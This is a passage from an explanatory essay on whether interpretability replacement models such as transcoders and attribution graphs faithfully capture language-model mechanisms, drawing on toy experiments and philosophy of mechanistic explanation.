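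The answer "Sacramento" is the best evidence in the table. If the network had only memorised that sentences about Dallas end in "Austin", replacing the Texas features should not have produced the capital of California. The effects on other features are weaker evidence, because the method guarantees some of them. The edges in the graph already give the direct effect of a feature's output on later features, so putting that output into the network must have the same direct effect within the range of layers chosen for the intervention. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge this and give most weight to changes in the network's answer.

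They chose their groups before measuring the effects, which makes it harder to fit the explanation to the results. But the need for negative multiples suggests that the features capture only part of the mechanism. If the Texas features were the network's only representation of Texas, setting them to zero should be enough. Ameisen and colleagues often found that it was not. In their own case studies, they usually tried several layers and used the one with the largest effect.

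*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) treats the Dallas case as the best available standard for this kind of work, but points out that the graph explains the replacement model, and explains the network only if the replacement model is faithful to it. The interventions reduce this problem but don't remove it, because the features that researchers manipulate still come from the transcoder. The experiment shows how Claude 3.5 Haiku responds when researchers push it in the "California" direction, but doesn't establish whether it normally uses that direction to represent the state.

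### How close was the match in 2025?

Ameisen and colleagues report several measures, and they test different things:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Full replacement chooses the same next token | 50% (18-layer network) |
| Average error in imitating the MLP outputs | 11.5% (18-layer network), 21.7% (Claude 3.5 Haiku) |
| Correlation between a feature's influence on another in the graph and the effect of removing it | 0.72 |
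| Similarity of a perturbation's effects in the network and the local model, one layer later | about 0.8, where 1 is the same direction |

The first two rows measure behavioural fidelity, or how closely the outputs match. The last two are closer to measures of mechanistic faithfulness because they depend on what happens after an intervention. The correlation, which comes from 20 prompts, shows that the graph predicts fairly well which features matter most to which others. Because it compares only rankings, it doesn't show that the graph gets the size of the effects right.

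A similarity of 0.8 also leaves a substantial error, because it corresponds to an angle of about 37 degrees between the two effects. Even if the local model's effect had the size that minimises the error at that angle, the squared error would be 1 − 0.8², or 36 per cent of the squared effect. The measured error was about 40 per cent, so most of the mismatch one layer later seems to be in the direction of the effect. The discrepancies grow over more layers, and errors in size become severe.

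Larger transcoders imitated the layers' outputs better, but their responses to perturbations seemed slightly less faithful. The effect was small, but it is a reason not to use the quality of the fit to judge whether a transcoder captures the layers' mechanism.

Two further scores describe how much of a graph consists of features rather than errors. The completeness score measures, for each node, the share of its input that doesn't come from errors. The replacement score measures the share of influence on the output that can be traced along whole paths back to the prompt, rather than to an error.

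Suppose the output depends on one feature, which depends on a second, which depends on a token in the prompt. If 20 per cent of the influence at each of these three steps comes from an error, completeness is 0.8, but only about 51 per cent (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8) of the influence on the output traces back to the prompt.

For one representative prompt, the cross-layer transcoder scored 0.80 on completeness and 0.61 on replacement. Separate transcoders for each layer scored nearly as well on completeness (0.78) but only 0.37 on replacement. Longer paths probably explain much of the gap in replacement, since each extra step adds error. On another prompt, paths averaged 3.7 steps with separate transcoders and 2.3 with the cross-layer transcoder.

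### What the method leaves out

Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they call their published cases a biased sample. The two Anthropic papers describe several reasons why a graph may be unhelpful:

- It does not explain attention. Asked in a multiple-choice question when the Second World War ended, Claude 3.5 Haiku chose the option with 1945. The graph traced the answer to a feature on the correct option but did not show how the network knew it was correct.
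- Errors can hide the mechanism. When a prompt disguised a request for malware with odd spelling and capital letters, nearly all the nodes on the disguised words were errors, so nobody could trace what had led to the refusal.
- A graph shows only active features. Sometimes the important event is that one feature has kept another inactive.
- Features can be too specific. Claude 3.5 Haiku completed twelve different prompts with "during", but no single feature was active on all twelve.

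Ameisen and colleagues add that even a transcoder with no error on its training data might have learned a different function from the network's, and would then fail to match the network on unfamiliar inputs. They try to reduce this risk by training on varied text and by matching every layer instead of only the final output. They still cannot guarantee that the mechanisms are the same, so they have to check afterwards.

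### Figures from 2026

Several groups have since trained cross-layer transcoders on openly available networks. *CLT-Forge* is a software library for this. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report the best-documented recent result in *Cross-Layer TopK*. They fix the total number of active features per token at 360, and training determines how those features are divided among the network's 36 layers.

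| Source | Network | Unexplained variation in MLP outputs | Replacement score | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *CLT-Forge* (2026) | GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B | about 20–30% | about 0.8 | about 0.95 |
| Zhuo and colleagues | Qwen3-8B-Base | 27% | 0.617 | 0.902 |

The networks and prompts differ, so the table is not a ranking. The 27 per cent is an average. In the hardest layers, near the middle of the network, giving every layer the same number of features left more than 40 per cent unexplained, and the new method reduced that by less than two percentage points.

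Zhuo and colleagues also found that a better replacement score does not always mean a better fit. Of the four designs they compared, an older one had the worst fit, with 32 per cent unexplained, but the second-best replacement score. They attribute the high score to its larger number of active features, 452 per token, which gives influence more routes around the error nodes. Neither of their graph scores measures the effect of perturbing the network.

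Progress on full replacement has been less visible. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review published in November, still reports agreement on only about half of prompts. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7 per cent for a network with 0.6 billion weights, but on its own set of prompts about memory tasks. Agreement depends heavily on how predictable the next token is, so this figure can't be compared directly with Anthropic's 50 per cent.

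Results for images are also mixed. *DifFRACT* (2026) replaced all 32 MLP layers of an image generator without adding back any errors. The new pictures kept the composition and style of the originals but differed in textures, small objects and sharp edges. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) found that an image classifier's performance stayed close to normal when transcoders replaced only late layers, but dropped when they replaced all the layers for every part of the image.

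### Other kinds of replacement

In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, Kim, Kim and colleagues replace the contents of the residual stream instead of the MLP layers. They train features to reconstruct the stream at each layer of an image network, then estimate how features in one layer affect those in the next. This avoids describing attention separately, which would be unwieldy for an image divided into hundreds of pieces.

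They also measure behaviour and internal causation separately. Across three networks, the features they selected accounted for 82 to 94 per cent of the network's preference for the right answer, compared with 27 to 30 per cent for randomly chosen features. When they removed selected features in one layer, the activations of selected features in later layers fell by 54 to 55 per cent on average, compared with 31 to 36 per cent for randomly chosen features. The two scales are not equivalent, but the method improves on random selection by much more in accounting for the answer than in finding features that drive one another.

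Another approach traces influence through the network's own neurons instead of trained features. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) found that explanations built from neuron activations could be about a hundred times smaller than those built from the outputs of MLP layers. This was unexpected because Ameisen and colleagues had found that neurons performed worse than transcoders on every measure they tried.

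Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, offer a partial explanation. They kept only the most active neurons in each layer, which at first gave a poor imitation of the network. After they trained a simple linear correction to the output, the result matched the network's predictions better than transcoders did, but it still reproduced the layers' outputs much less accurately. Some of what transcoders learn in order to fit a layer may therefore have little effect on the network's predictions.

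They also compared how the outputs of a layer and its transcoder respond to very small changes in the input. On a scale where 1 is perfect alignment, one transcoder scored about 0.3. Features that closely resembled single neurons reached that score by themselves, while all the other features together scored about 0.05. This test covers only small changes and transcoders for single layers, but it is more direct than comparing outputs. It suggests that features resembling single neurons, which transcoders were meant to replace, are the most likely to describe the layer correctly.

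## Can a model predict well and still have the wrong parts?

Nobody knows in advance how a commercial language model works, so researchers can't simply check whether a transcoder has the right mechanism. They have therefore studied systems whose true mechanism they know because they simulated or built it. Zang and colleagues did this with the Hodgkin–Huxley equations in September 2026.

### Finding the gates from current and voltage

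Zang and colleagues simulated 2,600 recordings from a squid axon. Some used a current clamp, which injects a chosen current and lets the voltage vary, and others used a voltage clamp. They trained models to take 15 milliseconds of current and voltage and predict the next 20. They kept n, m and h in separate files, which they opened only after choosing the final models.

The main model describes the membrane with a few numbers between 0 and 1, called its latent state. Each number moves towards a final value at a speed that depends on the voltage, and the current is a sum of terms like Hodgkin and Huxley's conductance terms from 1952. So the model starts with much of their framework, but without the number of gating variables, the powers or the rates.

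Zang and colleagues applied four tests:

1. **Prediction.** They ran the model forward with no further measurements to correct it, and compared its response with the simulated one.
2. **Decoding.** They fitted a formula that converts the latent state and the voltage into n, m and h.
3. **Transfer.** They applied the same formula, unchanged, to kinds of stimulus that the model had not been trained on, such as slow ramps.
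4. **Law of change.** They used the formula to convert the model's rates of change into rates for n, m and h, and compared these with the Hodgkin–Huxley equations.

The typical prediction error was 63 per cent of the response's standard deviation with one latent number. It fell to 45 per cent with three, and separate training runs gave almost identical errors. Adding more latent numbers reduced the error only gradually. This is encouraging because the Hodgkin–Huxley equations have three gating variables, and the training data did not specify that number.

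Decoding also went well on familiar kinds of stimulus, where three latent numbers gave an R² of 0.995 (1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than guessing the average). But one latent number gave 0.937 in a comparable run, because n, m and h are correlated and the formula also used the voltage. A high decoding score is therefore weak evidence that a model has the right number of parts. On unfamiliar stimuli, three latent numbers scored only 0.38, and six scored 0.84.

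### Right values, wrong rates

The fourth test is clearest under voltage clamp, where the model doesn't have to predict the voltage. These are the scores for m, all from the same moments in the recordings:

| Latent numbers | m decoded from voltage alone | m decoded from voltage and latent state | Rate of change of m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.976 | 0.992 | 0.27 |
| 5 | 0.976 | 0.994 | 0.30 |
| 6 | 0.976 | 0.994 | 0.11 |

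The voltage alone gives a good estimate of m because m changes quickly. Its time constant is at most about half a millisecond, so m is usually close to the value it would settle at if the voltage stayed constant. Knowing that value doesn't require knowing how m reaches it. Adding the latent state removed 67 to 77 per cent of the remaining decoding error, but the implied rates were still inaccurate.

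The equations show how a small error in the value becomes a large one in the rate. If e is the decoded value minus the true value, and τ is the time constant, then

error in the rate = (implied rate − correct rate for the decoded value) − e/τ

Suppose the decoded value is 0.02 too high. The last term is then only 0.01 per millisecond if the time constant is 2 milliseconds, but 0.2 per millisecond if it is 0.1 milliseconds. The term in brackets measures a separate error, which occurs when the model changes at the wrong rate even for the decoded value. The two errors can cancel or add up, so models with almost the same decoding score can have very different rates.

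With three latent numbers, the rates scored higher for the slower variables, at about 0.90 for n and 0.74 for h. For m, the implied and true rates were almost uncorrelated where the time constant was below 0.16 milliseconds, although the decoded values were as accurate there as elsewhere.

A low score could also mean that the test is faulty. To check this, Zang and colleagues transformed the true gating variables with known formulas and ran the same test on them. The rate of m scored 0.995 after a linear transformation and 0.970 after a non-linear one, so the test can detect the right dynamics when they are present.

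They also tried a comparison that involves no derivatives. Starting from each decoded value, they compared the model's value 0.1 milliseconds later with the value the equations give. The scores were at least 0.998, but only because a gating variable hardly changes in so short a time. When they compared only the changes, the score for m was 0.14.

Another fault was that the decoded m typically jumped by 0.21 to 0.25 when the voltage changed suddenly, because the formula used the voltage as an input. In the equations, m does not jump when the voltage does. Some of the apparent success at recovering m therefore came from following the voltage.

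### How far the result reaches

Other kinds of model had the same problem. S4D, a model designed for long sequences, predicted best and decoded m with a score of 0.993, but it scored only 0.41 on m's rate.

Zang and colleagues also compared two versions of a method for finding simple equations, only one of which received the experimenter's command as an input. The two versions decoded the gating variables about equally well on unfamiliar stimuli (0.74 each). Under voltage clamp, the version with the command scored 0.63 on its rates of change, while the version without it scored −0.12, which is worse than guessing the average. The version without the command had no way to respond to the intervention, but the decoding scores did not show this.

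The data were simulated with one fixed set of constants, and the findings apply to the models and conversion formulas that Zang and colleagues tried. A better formula might find better dynamics in the same models. They tried larger formulas and finer time steps, but neither closed the gap. Fitting the formula to the rates as well as the values lowered the rate error, but in four models it reduced decoding accuracy by 4 to 8 percentage points and left an error nearly as large as the rates themselves.

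The models were also far from perfect predictors. Their error was about 15 per cent of the standard deviation under voltage clamp, but 65 to 76 per cent under current clamp with three to six latent numbers. Even with six, they got the number of impulses exactly right in only about half of the test windows. The experiment shows that a researcher can decode a hidden variable almost perfectly from a model that has the wrong law for it, but not that a model with the wrong dynamics can predict an axon almost perfectly. Finding a familiar quantity inside a network is therefore not enough to show that the network has the right law for it.

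### A feature for a single data point

A transcoder can match its target much more closely and still contain a part that the target lacks. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, demonstrated this with about the simplest layer possible, one that takes a list of numbers and removes their minus signs. For each number x it computes

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

A transcoder trained on random inputs to this layer learned almost exactly these pairs of features. Olah then made one particular input, with 1 in the first three places and 0 elsewhere, appear in 5 per cent of the training data. The transcoder now learned a feature for that input as a whole:

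contribution to each of the first three outputs = ReLU(λ(x₁ + x₂ + x₃) − b)

The layer processes the repeated input like any other, so this feature describes a mechanism the layer doesn't have. The ordinary features for the first three places also stopped responding to the repeated input.

To see what goes wrong, take λ = 1 and b = 2 and suppose that no other feature is active. On the repeated input, the feature gives 3 − 2 = 1 in each of the three places, which is correct. Now reduce the second number to 0.5:

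| Input | Layer's output | Transcoder's output |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| 1, 0.5, 1 | 1, 0.5, 1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 |

In the layer, each output depends on one input. In the transcoder, each of these outputs depends on all three.

Such features form only if the input is repeated in the transcoder's training data and training penalises activity. A special feature helps only because the penalty is smaller for one active feature than for three. Olah varied both conditions and found that the amount of memorisation depended on their product. But if the network itself has memorised an input, a faithful transcoder *should* have a feature for it.

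Olah's remedy uses the Jacobian, a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. Training penalises any difference between the layer's Jacobian and the transcoder's. Comparing the full tables would take a lot of computation, so Olah compared the responses to random small changes, which gives the same result on average. This removed the special feature, but some of the ordinary features remained slightly distorted.

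The remedy has two known weaknesses. A transcoder can adjust its Jacobian with features that have large weights but are barely active, and the penalty on activity does little to prevent this. Also, if a real network spreads each concept over many neurons that also represent other concepts, its Jacobian will include side effects that an interpretable description should leave out. Olah therefore doesn't recommend matching the Jacobian perfectly. He presents the study as preliminary and has low confidence in its claims, but the example shows that a transcoder can contain a part that the real network lacks.

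### A language model with known parts

Removing minus signs is a very different task from modeling language. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a small language model on children's stories and designed its parts to be easy to identify. Each MLP layer has 8,192 neurons, but only eight can be active at a time, and most of the neurons they examined respond to something a person can name, such as loud sounds. A layer's output is the sum of eight known lists of numbers, one from each active neuron.

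They then trained a transcoder on one layer, with as many features as the layer has neurons and the same number active at a time, so it could have copied the layer exactly. Its squared error was only about 1 per cent of the size of the output. But when they matched each neuron to the feature with the most similar output direction, the average cosine similarity was 0.709, which corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees.

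This is much better than chance, which would give roughly 0.24 for lists of this length. It is also better than the similarity of 0.465 for a sparse autoencoder, which had an error of 3.8 per cent and reconstructs the layer's output from that same output rather than predicting it from the input. So predicting the output from the input seems to help in finding the real parts. However, the average counts every neuron equally, while the error depends mostly on neurons that are often active. Some of the mismatch may come from rarely active neurons, which the transcoder could miss with little effect on its error.

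### Skipped steps in cross-layer transcoders

Olah points out that an ordinary transcoder's method can't differ very much from the network's, because it has to reproduce each layer's output in a single non-linear step. Similarly, two sorting programs with the same memory contents after every step would probably have to use the same method. A cross-layer transcoder is less restricted, because its early features can supply a later layer's output directly.

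Researchers tested whether this happens on a network whose weights they had set by hand. The inputs a, b, c and d are each +1 or −1, and the final output is 1 only if a differs from b *and* c differs from d. The first layer checks the two pairs:

e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1), g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

The second layer combines the results:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

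If a and b differ, either e or f is 1. Likewise, if c and d differ, either g or h is 1. The second layer produces an output only if it receives two 1s.

Separate transcoders for the two layers recovered both steps. A cross-layer transcoder also reproduced every output perfectly, but it used no features in the second layer. Its eight features in the first layer worked as a lookup table, mapping the inputs directly to the final answer.

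A simplified version of this table needs only four features, one for each combination of inputs that gives 1:

ReLU(±(a − b) ± (c − d) − 3)

For a = 1, b = −1, c = 1 and d = −1, the feature with two plus signs gives 2 + 2 − 3 = 1, and the other three give 0. One can show with a little algebra that the sum of these four features equals the network's output for every input between −1 and 1, including fractions. They differ only outside that range. For example, with a = 1.5, b = −1.5 and c = d = 0, the network gives 1 and the table gives 0.

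So no test on inputs within that range could reveal that the simplified table skips a step, but an intervention inside the network does. If someone sets e, f, g and h to zero before the second layer uses them, the network always outputs 0, even though those values make no difference to the answer according to the table.

The training objective favours such shortcuts. The penalty applies to active features, and once an early feature is active, letting it write to more layers adds little to the penalty. Some designs also penalise the size of what a feature writes, but they measure the combined length of all its outputs. Nine outputs of length 1 at right angles have a combined length of √9 = 3, whereas for nine separate features with one such output each, the lengths add up to 9.

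The evidence from real language models is less direct. In GPT-2, a small model from 2019, the researchers' cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones. Separate transcoders, trained together on the same data, had similar numbers in every layer. In graphs made with a cross-layer transcoder for Gemma 2, a small open model from Google, nearly all the influence on the answer came from the first two layers. In graphs made with separate transcoders, the influence was spread fairly evenly across the layers.

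Separate transcoders and a cross-layer transcoder gave quite different explanations of the same prediction by Gemma 2. The model completes a standard software licence with "sell" after the words "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or". The separate transcoders had features that respond to lists of present-tense verbs in many kinds of text. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model predicted "selling" instead, and the same intervention had a similar effect on a licence they had made up. This suggests that general knowledge of grammar contributes to the answer. The cross-layer transcoder had no corresponding features, and its graph made the answer look purely memorised.

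The researchers acknowledge that they don't know the true circuit for the licence, so the separate transcoders might have invented the intermediate step. The two kinds of transcoder for Gemma 2 also came from different research groups, so differences in training may explain part of the contrast. A lookup table may be impractical for larger problems. With ten pairs of inputs instead of two, it would need 1,024 features for the combinations that give 1. But the penalty ignores inactive features, so a large table incurs little penalty as long as the transcoder has room for it.

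Critics raised several other objections:

- One thought that the licence example might show only that the transcoder had missed a feature in this particular case. The researchers replied that missing intermediate features is exactly what they claim, and that the objective encourages it.
- Another cared about unfaithful circuits only if they lead to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs, and suggested trying inputs other than +1 and −1. The researchers answered that two methods of multiplication can agree on all numbers and still be different methods.
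- A third had already tried a version of the most obvious remedy, which is to charge for a feature's output to each layer separately. On the Qwen 3 models, it made little difference to how active features were spread over the layers.

The second objection is reasonable if the goal is only to forecast outputs. But predicting what will happen when part of the network is damaged or edited also requires the intermediate step, even if no ordinary input reveals it.

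### Many circuits for one behaviour

Unlike the hand-built network, which had one intended mechanism, a trained network may not have a single best description. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained very small networks on logical functions, including XOR (which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1), and then searched for every explanation that met the usual standards.

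There are several ways to compute XOR. One method asks whether at least one input is 1 and whether they are not both 1. Another looks for either of the two winning combinations:

| a | b | a OR b | NOT (a AND b) | a AND NOT b | b AND NOT a | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first method combines the third and fourth columns with AND, and the second combines the fifth and sixth with OR. Both produce the same final column, but their intermediate results differ, so it makes sense to ask which method a network uses.

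Méloux and colleagues first looked for circuits, meaning subsets of the network that still compute XOR when everything else is removed. A network with two hidden layers of three neurons each contained 85 perfect circuits. They then tried to interpret each neuron in a circuit as a logical operation, and found an average of about 536 consistent interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in all.

In the other direction, they started with two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that could hold the intermediate results. To test a match, they changed an intermediate result in the algorithm, made the corresponding change in the network, and checked whether both gave the same output. They found 159 perfect matches, including at least one for each algorithm.

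As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one interpretation. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number, up to about four functions. In a bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

The 85 circuits are less troubling than they seem, partly because networks can contain redundant routes, so several circuits may be real at once. XOR also has only four basic inputs, to which Méloux and colleagues added some noise, and these provide little evidence for telling explanations apart. The two algorithms are more troubling, because both passed a test that involved changing the network's internal values. Méloux and colleagues accept that this may not matter to someone who only needs an explanation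 that predicts and controls the network. If an explanation has to be unique, they suggest stricter standards, such as accounting for the parts of the network that it leaves out.

Transcoders can also differ from one training run to the next. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained them from different random starting points and looked for features that reappeared. In a transcoder with about 32,000 features, about 9,800 had a close match in another run, and 7,600 of these closely resembled single neurons. In a transcoder with a million features, only about 22,000 had a match, and just under half of those resembled single neurons.

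Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that only the neuron-like features recur. That is too strong for the largest transcoder, but most of the other features did not recur, so another run would have given a researcher different parts to interpret. A feature that does recur isn't necessarily real, since Olah's repeated input would presumably produce the same false feature every time.

### Simplified models on unfamiliar inputs

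Researchers had found a related problem before transcoders became common. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained small language models to close brackets of twenty types in long sequences nested up to ten levels deep. They then simplified part of each model's attention and compared the simplified model with the original.

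A simplified model that kept only four dimensions of the numbers controlling attention made the same prediction as the original almost every time on familiar arrangements of brackets. On arrangements that had not appeared in training, the original was still nearly always right, but the simplified model often disagreed with it. The simplified model seems to have kept coarse information, such as whether a bracket was at an odd or even nesting level, and lost finer details that the original needed for unfamiliar sequences.

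In another simplification, Friedman and colleagues made the model attend only to the bracket it had scored highest, instead of spreading its attention. On sequences nested more deeply than any in training, this version did slightly better than the original, so someone who studied the simplified version would have overestimated the original.

Models trained to complete Java code showed a similar gap. Simplified versions matched the originals less well on other programming languages, especially when the next word repeated an earlier one. But there was no clear gap on more deeply nested Java, so the effect depends on the kind of unfamiliar input.

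These simplifications compressed parts of existing models instead of training new components, so they aren't direct evidence about transcoders. But they show why a match on ordinary inputs is a limited test. A match on a single input, as with the local replacement models, is an even weaker test. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) makes the same point about circuits.

### Which check finds which fault?

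The experiments involve four kinds of fault, and each needs a different check:

| Fault | Clearest example | Check that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Extra parts | The feature for a repeated input | Change the input slightly and compare the responses of the layer and the transcoder |
| Missing steps | The cross-layer lookup table | Block what one layer passes to the next in the original network |
| Right values with the wrong dynamics | The decoded m | Compare rates of change under interventions, not just values |
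| Several explanations that fit equally well | Two algorithms for XOR | Search for rivals, then look for an intervention on which they disagree |

Each check catches an error that the other misses. Small changes to the input expose Olah's extra feature, but they would not expose the simplified lookup table, which responds to inputs between −1 and 1 exactly as the network does. Blocking a connection in the network exposes the missing step, but it can't expose the extra feature, because nothing in Olah's layer corresponds to that feature and could be blocked.

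If removing a feature from the transcoder changes nothing, the feature may be surplus, or other features may be making up for its loss. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026) found that removing a single feature from a cross-layer transcoder usually had no effect, because other features compensated. On average, only about 185 features in one language model and 255 in another made any difference when removed alone.

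Comparing rates of change requires knowing the true rates. Zang and colleagues knew them only because they had simulated the axon. Researchers can make a similar comparison for a layer of an artificial network without a simulation, because they can calculate the layer's exact response to any small change.

The hardest case is choosing between rival explanations that pass the same tests. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* notes that comparing outputs can only distinguish mechanisms that behave differently. Interventions can distinguish more of them, but Méloux and colleagues found two algorithms that both passed an intervention test perfectly. To choose between such explanations, a researcher needs another test on which they predict different results, and can look for one only after someone has thought of the second explanation.

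## How would each side judge a replacement model?

Craver, Weber and Levy developed their standards for the axon roughly a decade or more before transcoders appeared, so their judgments of a replacement model have to be inferred. There is less need to guess about the evidence, because the Anthropic researchers published their tests and described what those tests leave open. The Dallas graph, which traces the answer "Austin" through an intermediate "Texas" step, is a good case to judge.

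### Are the features real parts?

By Craver's standard, a replacement model explains how a network works only if its features correspond to real parts of the network. His five tests give mixed results for the "Texas" features:

| Craver's test | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| It has a stable cluster of properties | In Shabalin and Piotrowski's experiments on other transcoders, most features did not reappear in a second training run | Doubtful |
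| Independent methods detect it | The same transcoder both identifies the features and supplies the means of changing them | Not met |
| Researchers can use it to change other things | Swapping in "California" features changes the answer to "Sacramento" | Met |
| It exists under the conditions that matter | The features are active on an ordinary prompt, but suppressing them takes values outside their normal range | Partly met |
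| It is relevant to the phenomenon | The same swap changes the answer in the expected way | Met |

The doubt about stability resembles the doubt about the gating particles. Ameisen and colleagues found that features seemed to become more specific as they made the transcoder larger, so the number of parts depends partly on the size they chose. The number of gating particles likewise depended on the power that Hodgkin and Huxley chose for n.

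Some arithmetic features have better support from independent methods. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, some features track the last digits and others track the approximate size of the numbers. Ameisen and colleagues note that other researchers had reached broadly similar conclusions by analysing neurons, and that another group had found related patterns in how networks represent numbers. Neither method uses a transcoder, so neither is likely to share all of a transcoder's errors.

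The arithmetic features also show how easily people can mislabel a part. Ameisen and colleagues could check each feature on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, and they found many mistakes in the labels they had based on text examples. They had thought one feature represented any sum ending in 5, but it responded only to adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. Nobody can check a "Texas" feature on every possible text about Texas, so its label may be partly what Craver calls a filler term, a name for an activity whose details are unknown.

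Kaplan and Craver's 2011 condition also requires the dependencies between a model's parts to match those in the mechanism. When Ameisen and colleagues used a separate transcoder for each layer, they saw "Copenhagen" features activate a "Denmark" feature, and the two kinds then reinforced each other over several layers. The graph from a cross-layer transcoder for the same prompt shows none of these interactions. If the network works this way, the cross-layer graph misses part of the network's organisation.

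Craver would probably call the Dallas graph a how-possibly model with some supporting evidence, and a sketch wherever an error node supplies part of the input. Lindsey and colleagues similarly describe their graphs as hypotheses about the network that need testing.

### Do the dependencies hold under intervention?

Weber's standard is easier to meet, because the account of the parts can be false as long as the relations between them still hold under intervention. The Dallas swap is the kind of evidence he would want, but it is harder to determine how far the relations extend.

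In the addition experiment, the graph correctly predicted that each intervention would disturb the route for last digits and mostly spare the route for approximate size, but it did not predict the new last digit. Claude 3.5 Haiku normally adds 36 and 59 correctly and answers 95. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, it answered 98, and when they suppressed the features for a number ending in 9, it answered 91. Doubling the remaining digit would explain the first answer, since 9 plus 9 ends in 8, but not the second, since 6 plus 6 ends in 2. By contrast, the Hodgkin–Huxley equations predict by how many millivolts the impulse will shrink when there is less sodium.

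Attention raises a problem about modularity. Ameisen and colleagues hold attention fixed when they intervene, much as the clamp held the voltage fixed. Hodgkin and Huxley went on to calculate an impulse without the clamp. The corresponding step would be to let attention respond to the intervention, which Ameisen and colleagues say their results do not cover. Their full replacement model does let attention vary, but the 50 per cent agreement on the next token was measured on ordinary prompts, without any intervention.

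A graph also describes a single prompt, whereas the 1952 equations apply to any stimulus. Ameisen and colleagues looked for connections between features that would hold on every prompt. Many of the strongest ones made no sense, because two features can have a large connection but never be active together, in which case the connection has no effect. The connections were much clearer among features for small-number addition. For example, features for answers ending in 5 received input from both "6 + 9" and "7 + 8" features. These relations hold across many sums, so they are closer to Weber's invariant generalisations than anything in the Dallas graph. However, they too describe the replacement model directly and the network only by inference.

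### Does the missing detail matter?

Levy would ask whether a graph leaves out only what is irrelevant to the question, and sometimes it does. Given "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the 18-layer research network completes the acronym with "DAG". Three features respond to the word "digital" in different contexts, but only the word's first letter matters here, so Ameisen and colleagues treat the three as one group. This seems to be an abstraction in Levy's sense. It is less secure than his abstraction from ion channels because the three features might have different effects on another prompt, whereas gates of one kind all do the same job.

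The treatment of attention looks more like a sketch, because the researchers leave it unexplained for lack of a method. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally", and the graph traces this to the earlier "Sally". The graph shows which word supplied the name but not how the network found that word. In simpler networks, attention picks out the word that followed the earlier "Aunt".

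The same graph can therefore be adequate for one question and not for another. Levenstein, Alvarez and colleagues (2020) take this view of models in general in *On the role of theory and modeling in neuroscience*. They distinguish problems about what a phenomenon is, how it comes about and why it exists, and argue that one must specify which problem a model is meant to solve before classifying it as descriptive or mechanistic.

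Removing the less influential nodes also leaves things out, but the loss can be measured. For one acronym prompt, a graph with 236 nodes had a completeness score of 0.87, one with 55 nodes scored 0.70, and one with 27 nodes scored 0.58. Someone who removes a feature at least knows what it was and how much it influenced the answer. But nobody knows what error nodes contain, so their contents can't be dismissed as irrelevant.

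### Auditing the Dallas graph

The Dallas explanation combines several claims, and the evidence for them varies. The last three columns are inferences from each philosopher's standard:

| Claim | Concerns | Evidence | Craver | Weber | Levy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The network and the local replacement model both answer "Austin" | Output | Certain, but the error terms guarantee the match | No explanation | No explanation | No explanation |
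| The answer depends on an intermediate step about the state | Cause | Strong: the swap to California gives "Sacramento" | Partial explanation | Explanation | Explanation, for a question about steps |
| "Texas" and "capital" contribute by largely separate routes | Cause | Moderate: suppressing "capital" hardly changes "Texas", with attention fixed | Plausible organisation | Some support for modularity | Relevant detail |
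| A memorised shortcut also contributes | Cause | Weak: connections in the graph; the swap shows only that other influences can override a shortcut | How-possibly | Not yet established | Relevant, so the account needs it |
| The "Texas" features are what the network itself uses | Part | Weak: the evidence all comes through one transcoder | How-possibly | Not needed | Not needed, if other parts would have the same effect |
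| Attention and errors do not affect the conclusion | Omission | Mixed: the swap worked without an account of either | Gap in a sketch | Limit on the range of the relations | Acceptable for some questions |

The two sides disagree most clearly about whether the "Texas" features are parts of the network. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the content of a representation, which is what it stands for, from its vehicle, which is the internal activity that carries the content. The word "feature" can mean either, which helps to explain the disagreement. The swap gives good evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku represents which state the question is about, but much weaker evidence that the transcoder has found the vehicle.

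Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, adopt three conditions for a representation from Jacqueline Harding. The activity must carry information about a property, the network must use that information, and changing the activity must be able to make the network misrepresent the property. The Dallas experiment does well on the last condition, because injecting "California" features makes the network answer as if Dallas were in California. But a pattern that merely overlapped with the network's own pattern could probably meet this condition too, since injecting it would inject part of the real one. Meeting all three conditions would therefore not settle the question about parts.

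### Where the comparison with the axon breaks down

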